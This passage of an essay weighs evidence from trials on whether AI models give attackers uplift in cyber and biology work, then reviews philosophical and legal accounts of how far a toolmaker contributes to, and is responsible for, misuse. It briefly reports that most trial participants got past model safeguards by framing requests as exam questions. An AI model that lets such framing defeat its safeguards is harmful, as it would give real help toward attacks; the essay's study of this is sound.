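Cybersecurity is easier to test realistically, because attacking a practice network requires much the same work as attacking a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned a randomized trial from RAND. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* explains that the first real cases of misuse had already appeared, but it was unclear how AI changes the danger from attackers below expert level. The 157 participants attempted a range of cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

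The training company Hack The Box ran a three-day competition with 36 challenges, then compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that the experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while the less skilled teams had weaker results. This would fit the earlier argument that a tool adds most for people with the judgement to use it. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those with agents may have differed from the others in preparation or talent.

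Some models have since improved enough to do such work alone. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest cybersecurity test in December 2026. The test simulates the computer network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It doesn't directly measure how much the models would help a person. But if a model can complete a whole task, a novice's success may depend mainly on getting access to the model and getting it to comply.

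### Whether to test novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, partly because the developers' commitments mention them and partly because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million is willing to carry out a certain attack. The expected number of willing people is then 100 among 100 million people without training and 0.1 among 100,000 specialists.

The case for testing experts is that they will benefit from a new model first. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a model may help them for a year or more before it can guide a beginner through a whole project. Developers who wait for novices to succeed in a trial may learn of the danger late. Known attackers have often had training too, like the virologist in Aum Shinrikyo.

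Trials with specialists can be worth running as an early warning even if most of the danger comes from novices, because improvement among specialists can be easier to detect. Suppose that a model raises novices' chance of success from zero to 0.1%, and specialists' chance from 10% to 30%. With the figures above, the model adds 0.1 expected successes among novices, five times the 0.02 it adds among specialists. But a trial would need about 3,000 novices using the model to have a 95% chance of seeing even one succeed, while a trial with about 125 specialists would have an 80% chance of detecting their improvement.

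Trials with human participants have so far tested only written plans. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for dangerous scenarios. Those with access to AI models scored significantly higher than those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that trials with experts will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ from each other far more than novices do. Success at original research is also harder to define than success at a known procedure. One solution to the differences between experts is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare that expert's two results. Half of the experts would use the model first.

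### Averages, safeguards and time

The low average in Active Site's trial seems to reflect a few people doing well while most failed, rather than everyone doing badly. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, only about 2% of the control group and 3% of the model group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. An attacker might well resemble these people, or a group might recruit someone like them. Only nine participants completed all three tasks, which is too few to tell whether models help this kind of person more or less than the average participant.

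The time limit probably mattered as well. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the subject between sessions, whereas a determined attacker could take years and get better at using the models. But the participants also had a working laboratory and all the supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, and Righetti accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate the real-world effect.

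The trials also handled safeguards differently. Active Site removed the classifiers, so its results show what the models could do, and the public versions might have helped less. Zhang and colleagues left the normal safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced the danger. That may be too strong, since an exam question can look much more innocent than a request for help with an attack.

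All the trials with published figures for novices tested models that are now old. The participants at Los Alamos used o1, a 2024 model, and most of the others used models from the first half of 2025. Righetti notes that developers launched four new leading models while Active Site's trial was still running. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, so the results of a trial that takes a year to organize will usually be for a model that people no longer use.

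Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions, and Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the trials to work out how scores on the quicker tests relate to uplift, so that developers can estimate each new model's uplift from its scores. This would work only if the relationship stays stable. In mid-2025 the tests suggested much more uplift than Active Site found, and the gap may shrink or grow as models stop making the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

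### Less skill, and more people able to do harm

The evidence supports the second step of the uplift argument for some kinds of work. Models from 2025 clearly reduced the knowledge a person needed to answer difficult questions at a computer. They may have saved some time in laboratory work, but they did not enable beginners to finish a demanding project. The second step also requires help beyond the baseline. Amazon's results did not meet this condition in three of four domains, where the model gave some expert-level instructions but did not materially improve people's plans.

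The third step, that more people can cause harm or the same people can cause more of it, has much less direct support. The participants did not want to hurt anyone, did not have to buy materials without attracting attention, and did not risk arrest. The trials can show that one obstacle has become smaller, but the effect on the number of attacks also depends on the other obstacles.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters knew the results of the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

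The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models complete the core tasks, compared with 5% without them. Given that fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%. The estimate may have risen less than the uplift because other obstacles would still stop many attackers, and because the question included accidental releases, some of which would happen however much help novices had.

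They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Later work found that newer models no longer make several serious mistakes, which is a reason to think these forecasts are too low.

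## Whether causal contribution can be measured and shifted

A tool that greatly raises a willing user's chance of success makes a large difference to how likely the harm is. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about degrees of causation can accept this, and it is enough to support a modest version of the uplift argument's fourth step, that the tool contributes more to the harm. The claim that a tool caused some percentage of a particular crime is much harder to defend. It is also misleading to say that a better tool shifts the contribution away from its user, because the user's contribution can grow at the same time.

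### The same tool in two people's hands

Suppose that a novice who wants to carry out a harmful project succeeds 5% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a certain tool. An expert with the same aim succeeds 90% of the time alone and 95% with the tool. Assume that people who don't want to do the harm never cause it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Points the tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|
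| Anyone without intent | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Novice with intent | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| Expert with intent | 90% | 95% | 5 |

The tool makes nine times as much difference to the novice as to the expert, so no single number describes its contribution to harm in general.

The novice's intent also makes a difference, and the tool makes that difference larger. Forming the wish to do harm raises a novice's chance of doing it from 0% to 5% without the tool, and from 0% to 50% with the tool. Talking a hundred such novices out of the project would have prevented about 5 successes before the tool existed and would prevent about 50 now.

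The difference made by the tool (45 points) and the difference made by the intent (50 points) add up to 95 points, although the novice's chance of success is only 50%. This is because 45 of the points require both the tool and the intent, so they are counted twice. The same double counting occurs with the number of potential thieves in the earlier example, which is also a product of several factors.

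Making the parts add up to the whole requires a rule for dividing those 45 points between the intent and the tool. One rule is to average what each factor adds over the two possible orders. If the intent comes first, it adds 5 points and the tool then adds 45. If the tool comes first, it adds nothing and the intent then adds 50. On average the intent gets 27.5 points and the tool 22.5. Under this rule, adding the tool lowers the novice's share of the total from 100% to 55% but raises the novice's contribution from 5 points to 27.5. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the tool cut the client's share by nearly half, but not that it reduced the amount the client contributed.

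### Counting the sets in which a cause was necessary

These figures describe the chances of success over many attempts. A court or a victim's family usually wants to know about a single past event. Several philosophers have tried to define how much each cause contributed to such an event.

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) begins with three walkers who lift a fallen tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two of them could have lifted it, so no walker's effort was necessary, and none was sufficient alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the rescue. Legal theorists often solve this problem with the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each walker passes the test because each was necessary to a pair that could have lifted the trunk.

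The test gives only a yes or a no. To get degrees from it, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which each person's action was necessary. They then divide each person's count by the total for everyone:

*βᵢ = #Cᵢ / Σⱼ #Cⱼ*

Here #Cᵢ is the number of sufficient sets in which person *i*'s action was necessary. Suppose a committee adopts a proposal if its chair or at least three of its other four members vote for it. In this case, all five do. The chair's vote is necessary in 11 sufficient sets, of which one contains only the chair, four add one other member and six add two. Each other member's vote is necessary in 3. The chair's degree of contribution is therefore 11/23, and each of the others has 3/23. The formula generalizes the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power.

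A stricter count would include only the sets in which every member is needed. Braham and van Hees reject this count because it would give the chair 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, even though the chair could have passed the proposal alone.

If a novice succeeded with the tool and would have failed without it, we can count the maker's release of the tool as one action and the novice's attempt as another. The index gives each a half, because the only sufficient set contains both actions and both are necessary to it. The shares would be the same whether the tool had raised the novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% or from 5% to 90%, provided that it was necessary on this occasion. Braham and van Hees accept this consequence. If a proposal needs 51 votes and passes because one member casts 35 and another casts 20, they say that the two contributed equally, "irrespective of their 'size'".

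If the user would have succeeded anyway, the user gets all the credit. A better tool can therefore change how often it gets half the credit, but it can never get more than half. In the example, the tool was necessary for at least 45 of every 50 successes by novices who had it, but possibly for only 5 of every 95 successes by experts who had it.

Braham and van Hees also have a refined index, which divides a person's action into parts. If one firm dumps two toxins in a river, another dumps a third, and it takes all three to kill the fish, the firms' shares are 2/3 and 1/3. This index looks more promising for the fourth step. If a project has four indispensable tasks and the tool does three of them, the tool's share would be 3/4.

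A tool's measured share of the causal contribution depends on how someone divides the work. If designing a device counts as one task and building it as another, a tool that does the designing has a share of 1/2. If designing counts as ten tasks and building still counts as one, the tool's share is 10/11. Braham and van Hees assume that each case has one appropriate division. That is reasonable when the contributions are litres of a toxin, but design work has no such unit.

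### Coming close to being sufficient

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that Braham and van Hees's index fails to capture their own idea of a cause's size. Kaiserman's own account starts from the observation that "more of a cause" can mean several things. If two companies break contracts worth £100 and £400, the second causes a larger part of the total loss. One factor can also make a larger difference than another, as when a war would have been shorter without one factor but would not have happened at all without the other.

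Kaiserman is interested in a further meaning. He holds that causing is all-or-nothing, but that several events can contribute to one causing in different degrees. His example is two people, Alice and Bob, who join hands around a tree. Neither surrounds the tree alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to surrounding it.

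On this account, several events together cause an effect only if they are jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them is. Each event's degree of contribution depends on how close it comes to being sufficient by itself:

*degree of contribution of Cᵢ = P(E | Cᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Cⱼ)*

P(E | Cᵢ) is the probability of the effect given the cause *Cᵢ* and the background conditions, and the division makes the degrees add up to 1. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, illustrate the formula with a car crash that a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm cause together. Suppose the driver was very drunk, and a crash was 90% likely given the drunkenness but only 20% likely given the rain. The drunkenness then contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. If the storm were violent and the driver only slightly drunk, the rain could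 contribute more than the drunkenness.

A common cause can distort such probabilities. For example, two events may both tend to happen in summer without either influencing the other. Kaiserman therefore amends the formula to use the probability that the effect would occur if someone intervened from outside to bring about the cause.

Surprisingly, under this measure a tool contributes less to harm when more people have it. For the novice who needed the tool to succeed, with the circumstances that allowed the plan to work held fixed, the chance that the tool leads to harm is the chance that the person who has it is willing, and the chance that the intent leads to harm is the chance that a willing person has the tool. If one person in 1,000 is willing and half of the population has the tool, the tool's degree of contribution is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.5), or about 0.2%. If only one person in 10,000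 has the tool, the figure is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.0001), or about 91%.

A maker who gave the tool to half the population would thus contribute far less to each crime than one who gave it to a few people. The wider release would still contribute more in total, because it would lead to 5,000 times as many crimes. But the measure depends on how common the tool and the intent are, and in a case like this one the tool's strength doesn't affect it.

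The result also depends on what the speaker treats as background. If the novice's intent is part of the background, the tool is sufficient by itself and its degree of contribution is 1, and the same is true of the intent if the tool is part of the background. The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" makes sense if the speaker takes for granted that people have guns. Kaiserman's account allows this because it makes every degree relative to the facts that people hold fixed, but it doesn't specify which facts a court or a legislature should hold fixed.

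Beebee and Kaiserman point out that a contribution also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Someone who tightens a loose screw on a tank engine may contribute very little to the threat the tank poses if many other people could have done the job and inspectors would have caught the problem. The same act could contribute a great deal if only one specialist was able to do it and noticed the screw by chance. Uplift depends on whether a tool's user could easily have got the same help elsewhere, and the tool's causal contribution may too.

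The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds instead that causal contributions tend to shrink along a chain of events. In an example that Beebee and Kaiserman quote, a match's dryness is 20% of the cause of its lighting, which is 40% of the cause of the next event, followed by two more steps of 40% and 50%. Multiplying these makes the dryness only 1.6% of the cause of the final explosion. If every step diluted the contribution like this, a toolmaker would contribute little, however good the tool was, because the maker acted so early.

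Beebee and Kaiserman reply that people can divide a chain into as many events as they like. They also compare two bombers. One lights a very slow fuse, and the bomb kills its victim days later. The other lights a fuse that fizzles out, but lightning then strikes the bomb and sets it off. The first bomber seems to have contributed more, although a great many small events separate the lighting of that fuse from the death. If they are right, the time between a tool's release and a crime is not in itself a reason to discount the maker's part. (Whether the user's free choice is such a reason is a different question.)

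### Two assassins and two criteria

Bernstein's puzzle in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* shows why many philosophers doubt that any measure of causal contribution can be right. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same person at the same time. In the first version, either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. Did each assassin contribute more to the death in the first version or in the second?

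One answer is that each assassin contributed more in the first version, where each did enough to kill the victim, than in the second, where each did only part of what it took. But each also seems more important in the second version, because either could have saved the victim by refusing to shoot, which neither could have done in the first. Bernstein doesn't choose between these answers. She thinks people use more than one idea of causation when they judge responsibility, and that no clear rule determines which one applies.

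Carolina Sartorio, who worked on a similar puzzle independently, draws a more radical conclusion in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. She observes that some theorists of war defend civilian immunity by saying that civilians contribute very little to an unjust war, which assumes that causation comes in degrees. She objects that there are at least two criteria for how much a cause contributes. One is how close it comes to being necessary for the effect, and another is how close it comes to being sufficient. These criteria rank the assassins' contributions in opposite orders, and Sartorio sees no general way to resolve the conflict.

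The novice and the expert raise the same problem. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, treats necessity and sufficiency as independent aspects of causation and analyses a probability for each. Applied to a tool, the probability of necessity is the chance that someone who succeeded with it would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who failed without it would have succeeded with it. The table adds a weaker and a stronger tool for comparison, and assumes that a tool never causes a user to fail who would have succeeded alone. (If a tool sometimes does this, by giving bad advice for example, the last two columns show the lowest possible values.)

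| User and tool | Success alone | Success with tool | Probability that the tool was necessary | Probability that it would be sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, weaker tool | 5% | 20% | 75% | 16% |
| Novice, original tool | 5% | 50% | 90% | 47% |
| Novice, stronger tool | 5% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| Expert, original tool | 90% | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The original tool contributes far more to the novice's success than to the expert's by the necessity criterion, but slightly more to the expert's by the sufficiency criterion, because it would turn half of the expert's few failures without it into successes. The claim that tools contribute most to the crimes of the unskilled relies on necessity, or on the number of points the tool adds.

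### Doing without degrees

Five philosophers argue against degrees at greater length in a paper about their own collaboration. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, that another put in most of the hours on routine tasks, and that a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions. None of them deserves to be called the degree of causation. (Helen Beebee had helped to set out Kaiserman's measure five years earlier, in a paper that took no position on whether such degrees affect anyone's liability.)

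Baron and colleagues first argue that degrees of causation aren't needed to explain differences in responsibility. Suppose three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid by a lake. All of the first person's liquid reaches the water, all of the second's evaporates, and a single drop of the third's gets in. The first person seems more culpable than the third, and Baron and colleagues say this is because the first caused more pollution. They see no need to add, as a defender of degrees might, that the first was more of a cause of the pollution. Where the harm has no parts, as with a death, they would use some other feature that comes in degrees, such as negligence or how necessary each act was. They recommend "cutting out the middleman", because whatever makes one act more of a cause than another can explain the difference in responsibility directly.

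This argument shows at most that people can manage without degrees. To show that they should, Baron and colleagues argue that nothing could combine the different features into a single ranking. Suppose three causes rank A, B, C by necessity, B, C, A by sufficiency, and C, A, B by closeness in time. If the majority of features decides the order of each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no cause comes first.

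Other rules have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can always produce an overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Arrow was writing about voters, but Baron and colleagues apply the theorem to features of causes. In this setting, the first condition is that a cause that ranks above another on every feature must also rank above it overall. The second is that the order of two causes must not depend on where a third ranks, and the third is that no single feature may always decide the result.

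The theorem is less of an obstacle if the features have numerical values on a common scale, because those values can be added. But nobody has shown how much necessity is equivalent to a day's closeness in time, so this solution is mostly theoretical for now.

Baron and colleagues limit their conclusion to single events. They find it plausible that one general kind of cause can be stronger than another, such as smoking being a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the British population. The claim that a tool adds 45 points to novices' chances is also general. Their objection would apply to a claim that the tool was 45% of the cause of a particular attack, but not to the result of a trial.

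### Three defences of degrees

The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas holds that causation comes in degrees. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) explains that he distinguishes a relative sense of degrees, in which one cause of an effect is more significant than another, from a more absolute one. The relative sense is less demanding because it doesn't require a fixed total for the causes to share. Someone could use it to say that one tool mattered more to a crime than another tool did to a similar crime, without giving either a percentage.

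Demirtas also warns against confusing degrees of causation with portions of an effect. If Suzy picks 600 apples and Billy picks 400, we can naturally say that Suzy caused 60% of the harvest, but most harms do not divide this way. When someone commits a murder with a tool's help, the murder cannot be split into the person's portion and the tool's portion.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, defend the principle, which puzzled Bernstein, that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution when other things are equal. They ask which measure of causal contribution would be most useful for assigning responsibility, rather than what people ordinarily mean by "more of a cause", and conclude that the measure should track sufficiency.

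In one of Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's cases, it takes ten units of a chemical to wipe out a species of fish in a river. One company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both acts were necessary, but the first company seems more responsible. They infer that a good measure must not give two causes the same value merely because both were necessary. The simple voting-power index gives each company a half, so it fails this test and is a poor guide to how much a powerful tool contributed.

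They also require that adding an independent cause should not reduce the contribution of the others. If two companies each dump enough to kill the fish, neither becomes less responsible when a third does the same. Anyone who thinks otherwise commits what Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy", the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. The voting-power index fails this requirement too, since each company's value falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the third is added. Kaiserman's measure meets it, because each company's act was sufficient by itself and so gets a 1.

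This requirement supports the point about shifting, because a user who becomes able to do harm with a tool has not done less just because a maker has also done something. The defence is less helpful for the rest of the uplift argument. In the table, the tool's probability of being sufficient is about the same for the novice and the expert. If responsibility followed that figure, a maker would be about as responsible for helping an expert who hardly needed the tool as for helping a novice who could do little without it.

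Illari and colleagues reply to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues by denying that degrees of causation have to be unique. They cite experiments in which ordinary people readily give graded judgements of cause, but their main argument is practical. Scientists usually have too many causes. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, and a list of everything that contributed would not show what to change. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know how much breakfast, insulin and yesterday's exercise each contributed. Researchers can measure each factor's effect on the probability, timing or severity of such an episode, and any of these measurements may help prevent the next one.

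The same measures suit harmful uses of tools. A tool might make an attack more likely to succeed, make it happen sooner or make it worse, and people who plan defences can use each measure without deciding which is the tool's true contribution. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, found a gain in speed on one task but no gain in the chance of finishing the whole project. Illari and colleagues concede, however, that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Their defence therefore helps with the fourth step but does not support the fifth, which concerns the makers' responsibility.

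### The version of the fourth step that survives

Sartorio's two criteria conflict when people compare a tool's help to a novice with its help to an expert. The fourth step depends on a different comparison, between a weaker and a stronger tool used by the same person. In the first three rows of the table, the stronger tool adds more points and is more likely to have been necessary and to be sufficient. Some measures, such as the voting-power index in a single case, are the same for both tools, but the weaker tool does not contribute more by either of Sartorio's criteria.

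The step therefore holds as a claim about differences in risk. For a given user, baseline and set of defences, the more a tool raises the chance of harm, the more it contributes to harms of that kind. People who accept degrees of causation can call this a larger degree, but the increases in risk can be compared without that idea. In the Florida case, it is reasonable to ask how much ChatGPT's answers raised the chance of the shooting or the likely number of deaths, but not what fraction of the shooting ChatGPT caused.

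This difference is the tool's uplift, so it does not necessarily grow with optimization power, and it shrinks when the baseline improves.

The problem is harder when two companies offer equally good tools. Suppose a novice consults both and gets the same complete plan from each, which raises the novice's chance of success from 5% to 50%. As with Bernstein's first pair of assassins, either one would have been enough. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own tool would have changed nothing, so a claim about the difference made has to cover the two tools together. To say what each company contributed separately, the uplift argument would need something like Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's rule that a second sufficient cause does not reduce the contribution of the first.

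## Whether the user's free choice shields the maker

The law has long punished people who help others commit crimes, even when the others freely chose to commit them. But the law usually requires that the helper wanted the crime to succeed, and makers of general tools rarely want that. Uplift alone is therefore a weak reason to blame a maker. It is more useful as evidence of how much harm the maker could foresee and how much a precaution would have prevented.

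### Why a free act seems to break the chain

The best support for the blame version of the neutrality claim is a rule that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended in a 1959 book on causation in the law. In one of their examples, a smoker throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a light breeze carries the flames to a forest, the smoker has caused a forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, even though the forest would not have burned without the cigarette.

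Under the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act), as *Trust and the Limits of Trust* states it, a person's conduct is not the legal cause of a result if another person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act came in between. The article identifies this doctrine as the main obstacle to holding people directly liable for homicide when they recklessly or negligently supply guns that others use in mass shootings.

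Hart and Honoré thought the rule reflects how people explain events. According to the encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law*, they held that someone who asks for a cause wants to know what was abnormal. Nobody explains a house fire by the presence of oxygen, although the fire needed it. An investigator works back from the harm and stops at the first new and independent abnormality. In a murder, that is usually the killer's decision, and the manufacture of the weapon is part of the background.

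The entry also describes a difficulty with this account. Suppose a man stabs someone, and the victim drowns when a bridge collapses under the ambulance on the way to hospital. A story that mentioned only the stabbing would leave out something important, but it isn't clear why adding the collapse should remove the stabbing from the story, since the stabbing put the victim in the ambulance.

In 1981, the philosopher Alan Gewirth gave the rule a moral form, which he called the principle of the intervening action. He holds that a person is not morally responsible for harm that results from their conduct only through someone else's action, if that other person knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or is reckless about it. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. If Abrams refuses and they carry out the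 threat, the terrorists, not Abrams, are responsible for the deaths.

The principle is persuasive in Abrams's case, but he gave the terrorists no help and could have stopped them only by doing something terrible. A toolmaker who leaves out a safeguard has supplied part of the means and might have prevented the harm for a little money.

There is still good reason to want a rule of this kind. Without one, a shop that sold kitchen knives would be responsible for every stabbing committed with them, and people would have to plan their lives around crimes that strangers might commit. Scholars have usually defended the doctrine on these grounds of autonomy and liberty, although *Trust and the Limits of Trust* challenges that defence.

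However, courts do not treat every deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. In a leading English case from 1970, young offenders on a supervised outing to the seaside damaged some yachts. Their vandalism was predictable, so it did not shield the government department in charge of them. *Causation in the Law* suggests that people generally bear more of the risk of another person's act when they gave that person a reason for it than when they only gave an opportunity. A tool that provides uplift gives its user an opportunity. A chatbot that talked someone into a crime would also be giving a reason, which would be a separate complaint against its maker.

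### A gun trader and a judge's telegram

A person's free choice to commit a crime doesn't always clear those who helped. Under criminal law's rules on complicity, an accomplice can be guilty of a crime that someone else committed. Capps attributes the usual explanation of these rules to the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who argued in 1985 that the law needs them because it doesn't treat a helper as having committed a crime through another person's voluntary act.

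Kaiserman discusses a case called Gun Trader, in which someone supplies the weapon for a killing. Suppose the trader knows whom the buyer plans to shoot, and sells him the gun so that he can do it. The buyer's choice is free, deliberate and informed, so Gewirth's principle would clear the trader of responsibility for the death. That is hard to accept, because the buyer's freedom doesn't excuse the trader for helping him.

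A real case from Alabama goes further, because the help may not have changed the outcome. In 1894 several relatives of a judge named John Tally set out on horseback to kill a man called Ross. Someone sent Ross a telegram to warn him, but Tally telegraphed the operator who was to deliver it and asked the operator to hold it back. The operator did, and the pursuers caught and killed Ross.

The killers had not asked for Tally's help and did not know about it. Ross might well have died even if he had received the warning. The Alabama Supreme Court still found Tally complicit in the murder and removed him from office. It held that an accomplice's help need not be necessary to the crime, as long as it makes the crime easier to commit.

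Tally's telegram may have provided very little uplift by the measures in the previous section. But he wanted Ross to die and acted to bring that about, which matters more to his guilt than how much he contributed. The case is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that only the killer is to blame, but it is much weaker evidence against a company that never wanted anyone to die.

A maker's intent affects how far it can defend itself by saying that the same information was available elsewhere. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's answers to the Florida gunman were available from public sources. That would not have excused a friend who gave him the same answers because he wanted the shooting to happen. Availability matters more for a company that did not want the harm, because it affects how much danger the company could have expected its product to add.

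### Whether accomplices are causes

Legal philosophers disagree about what makes an accomplice responsible, but several reject the idea that the free act of the principal, the person who carries out the crime, breaks the causal link between the accomplice and the harm. Moore lists that idea among the "bad reasons" for thinking that accomplice liability is not about causation. He distinguishes accomplices who truly cause the harm, those whose help was necessary for it, those whose help raised the chance of it, and those who are culpable because of their state of mind. A tool's maker would most often resemble the accomplice who raises the chance of harm, since uplift makes a willing user more likely to succeed.

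Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, agrees with Moore that some wrongs consist in causing things, but argues that there are several kinds of causal contribution. An accomplice contributes "to and through" the principal's act, and in Gardner's view Moore's account does not allow for the different ways of doing this. *Causation in the Law* treats killing with a spring-gun, a trap that fires when the victim touches it, as direct, however complicated the mechanism. It treats hiring a killer as an indirect contribution, because the money has its effect through another person's decision.

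If Gardner is right, the user's choice changes how a maker contributes to the harm but does not eliminate the contribution. A company whose robot attacked someone by itself would be more like the owner of the spring-gun. A company whose program designed a weapon for a willing user would be more like the person who lent a killer a gun, if it was at fault at all.

Kaiserman's *Against accomplice liability* makes the most radical proposal, arguing that criminal law should stop making a helper's guilt depend on the principal's. Instead, each person should be guilty according to how much they contributed to causing the harm, whether or not their contribution passed through someone else's action. A larger contribution would mean a more serious crime. The proposal would be hard to apply to toolmakers because there are disputes over how to measure contributions.

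However, his measure does suggest why a free choice so often seems to break the chain of causation. By that measure, an event's contribution depends on how likely it makes the harm. Suppose one in 10,000 of the guns a shop sells is used to kill someone. After a sale to an unknown customer, a killing is still very unlikely. It becomes very likely once the customer decides to shoot someone, so that decision seems to account for almost all of the harm. But if the customer has already chosen a victim and lacks only a weapon, the sale itself makes a killing likely.

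The customer acts just as freely in both cases, but the sale looks more serious in the second because the killing is easier to predict. Free choices may therefore seem to break the causal chain because most of them are hard to predict, not because they are free. A follower of Hart and Honoré could reply that a predictable choice still belongs to the person who makes it. That is a reason to keep blaming the customer, but it does not show that the seller is innocent.

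### From uplift to fault

Uplift increases what users can do without making them do it. If one person bypasses another's will, for example by hypnosis, drugs or deception, the law treats the second person as the first's "innocent agent". Someone who tricks a nurse into injecting poison has, in law, killed the patient directly. A tool that designs a poison at a user's request does not bypass the user's will. Even if the tool does 99% of the work, the user knows what the poison is for and can still decide not to use it.

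The uplift argument's fifth step, that makers bear more responsibility, therefore needs support from facts about the makers. The most important are what they knew about misuse, what they could have foreseen, and what they could have prevented at reasonable cost. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the last point as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent for not taking a precaution if

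*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If a precaution would only reduce the probability, *P* is the size of the reduction.

Suppose a company could install a filter that would cost $3 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use the company's chatbot in an attack that does $500 million of damage. If the filter halved this chance, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 million a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. But if nine-tenths of the attackers it stopped would succeed anyway with help from the internet, it would prevent an expected loss of only $500,000 a year, and the formula would not require it.

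So uplift affects responsibility, because it helps determine how much harm a precaution can prevent. By the same calculation, a maker's duties can change even when the tool does not. If the public sources disappeared, the filter would become worth its cost. The formula is cruder than moral judgement, since it puts a price on deaths and leaves out who benefits from the tool and who suffers. It also requires the company to estimate the chance of an attack, which the trials described earlier show is difficult.

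A maker's knowledge can matter even in criminal law, where the standard is usually higher. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares three American cases about things that injured people. In one, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that executives had known of a flaw in the fuel tank. In another, Arizona prosecutors brought no charges against the company behind a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

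In California, by contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller knew that she was not strong enough to control them, and had ignored warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. (The state's Supreme Court later clarified what she had to have known for the killing to be murder.)

These cases support the view that knowing about a specific danger can create responsibility even without any wish to harm. But they involve fuel tanks and dogs, which do not make free and informed choices. When a person misuses a tool, the maker can also argue that someone else decided to do the harm, and American courts have given that defence great weight.

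### What American courts look for beyond supplying the means

The US Supreme Court has repeatedly considered whether the supplier of a useful product or service is liable when customers break the law with it. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax, the first home video recorder, to copy television programmes. As Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Sony won five to four. The majority held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Many people recorded programmes just to watch them later, and the children's television host Mr. Rogers testified that he was glad when families did this with his show.

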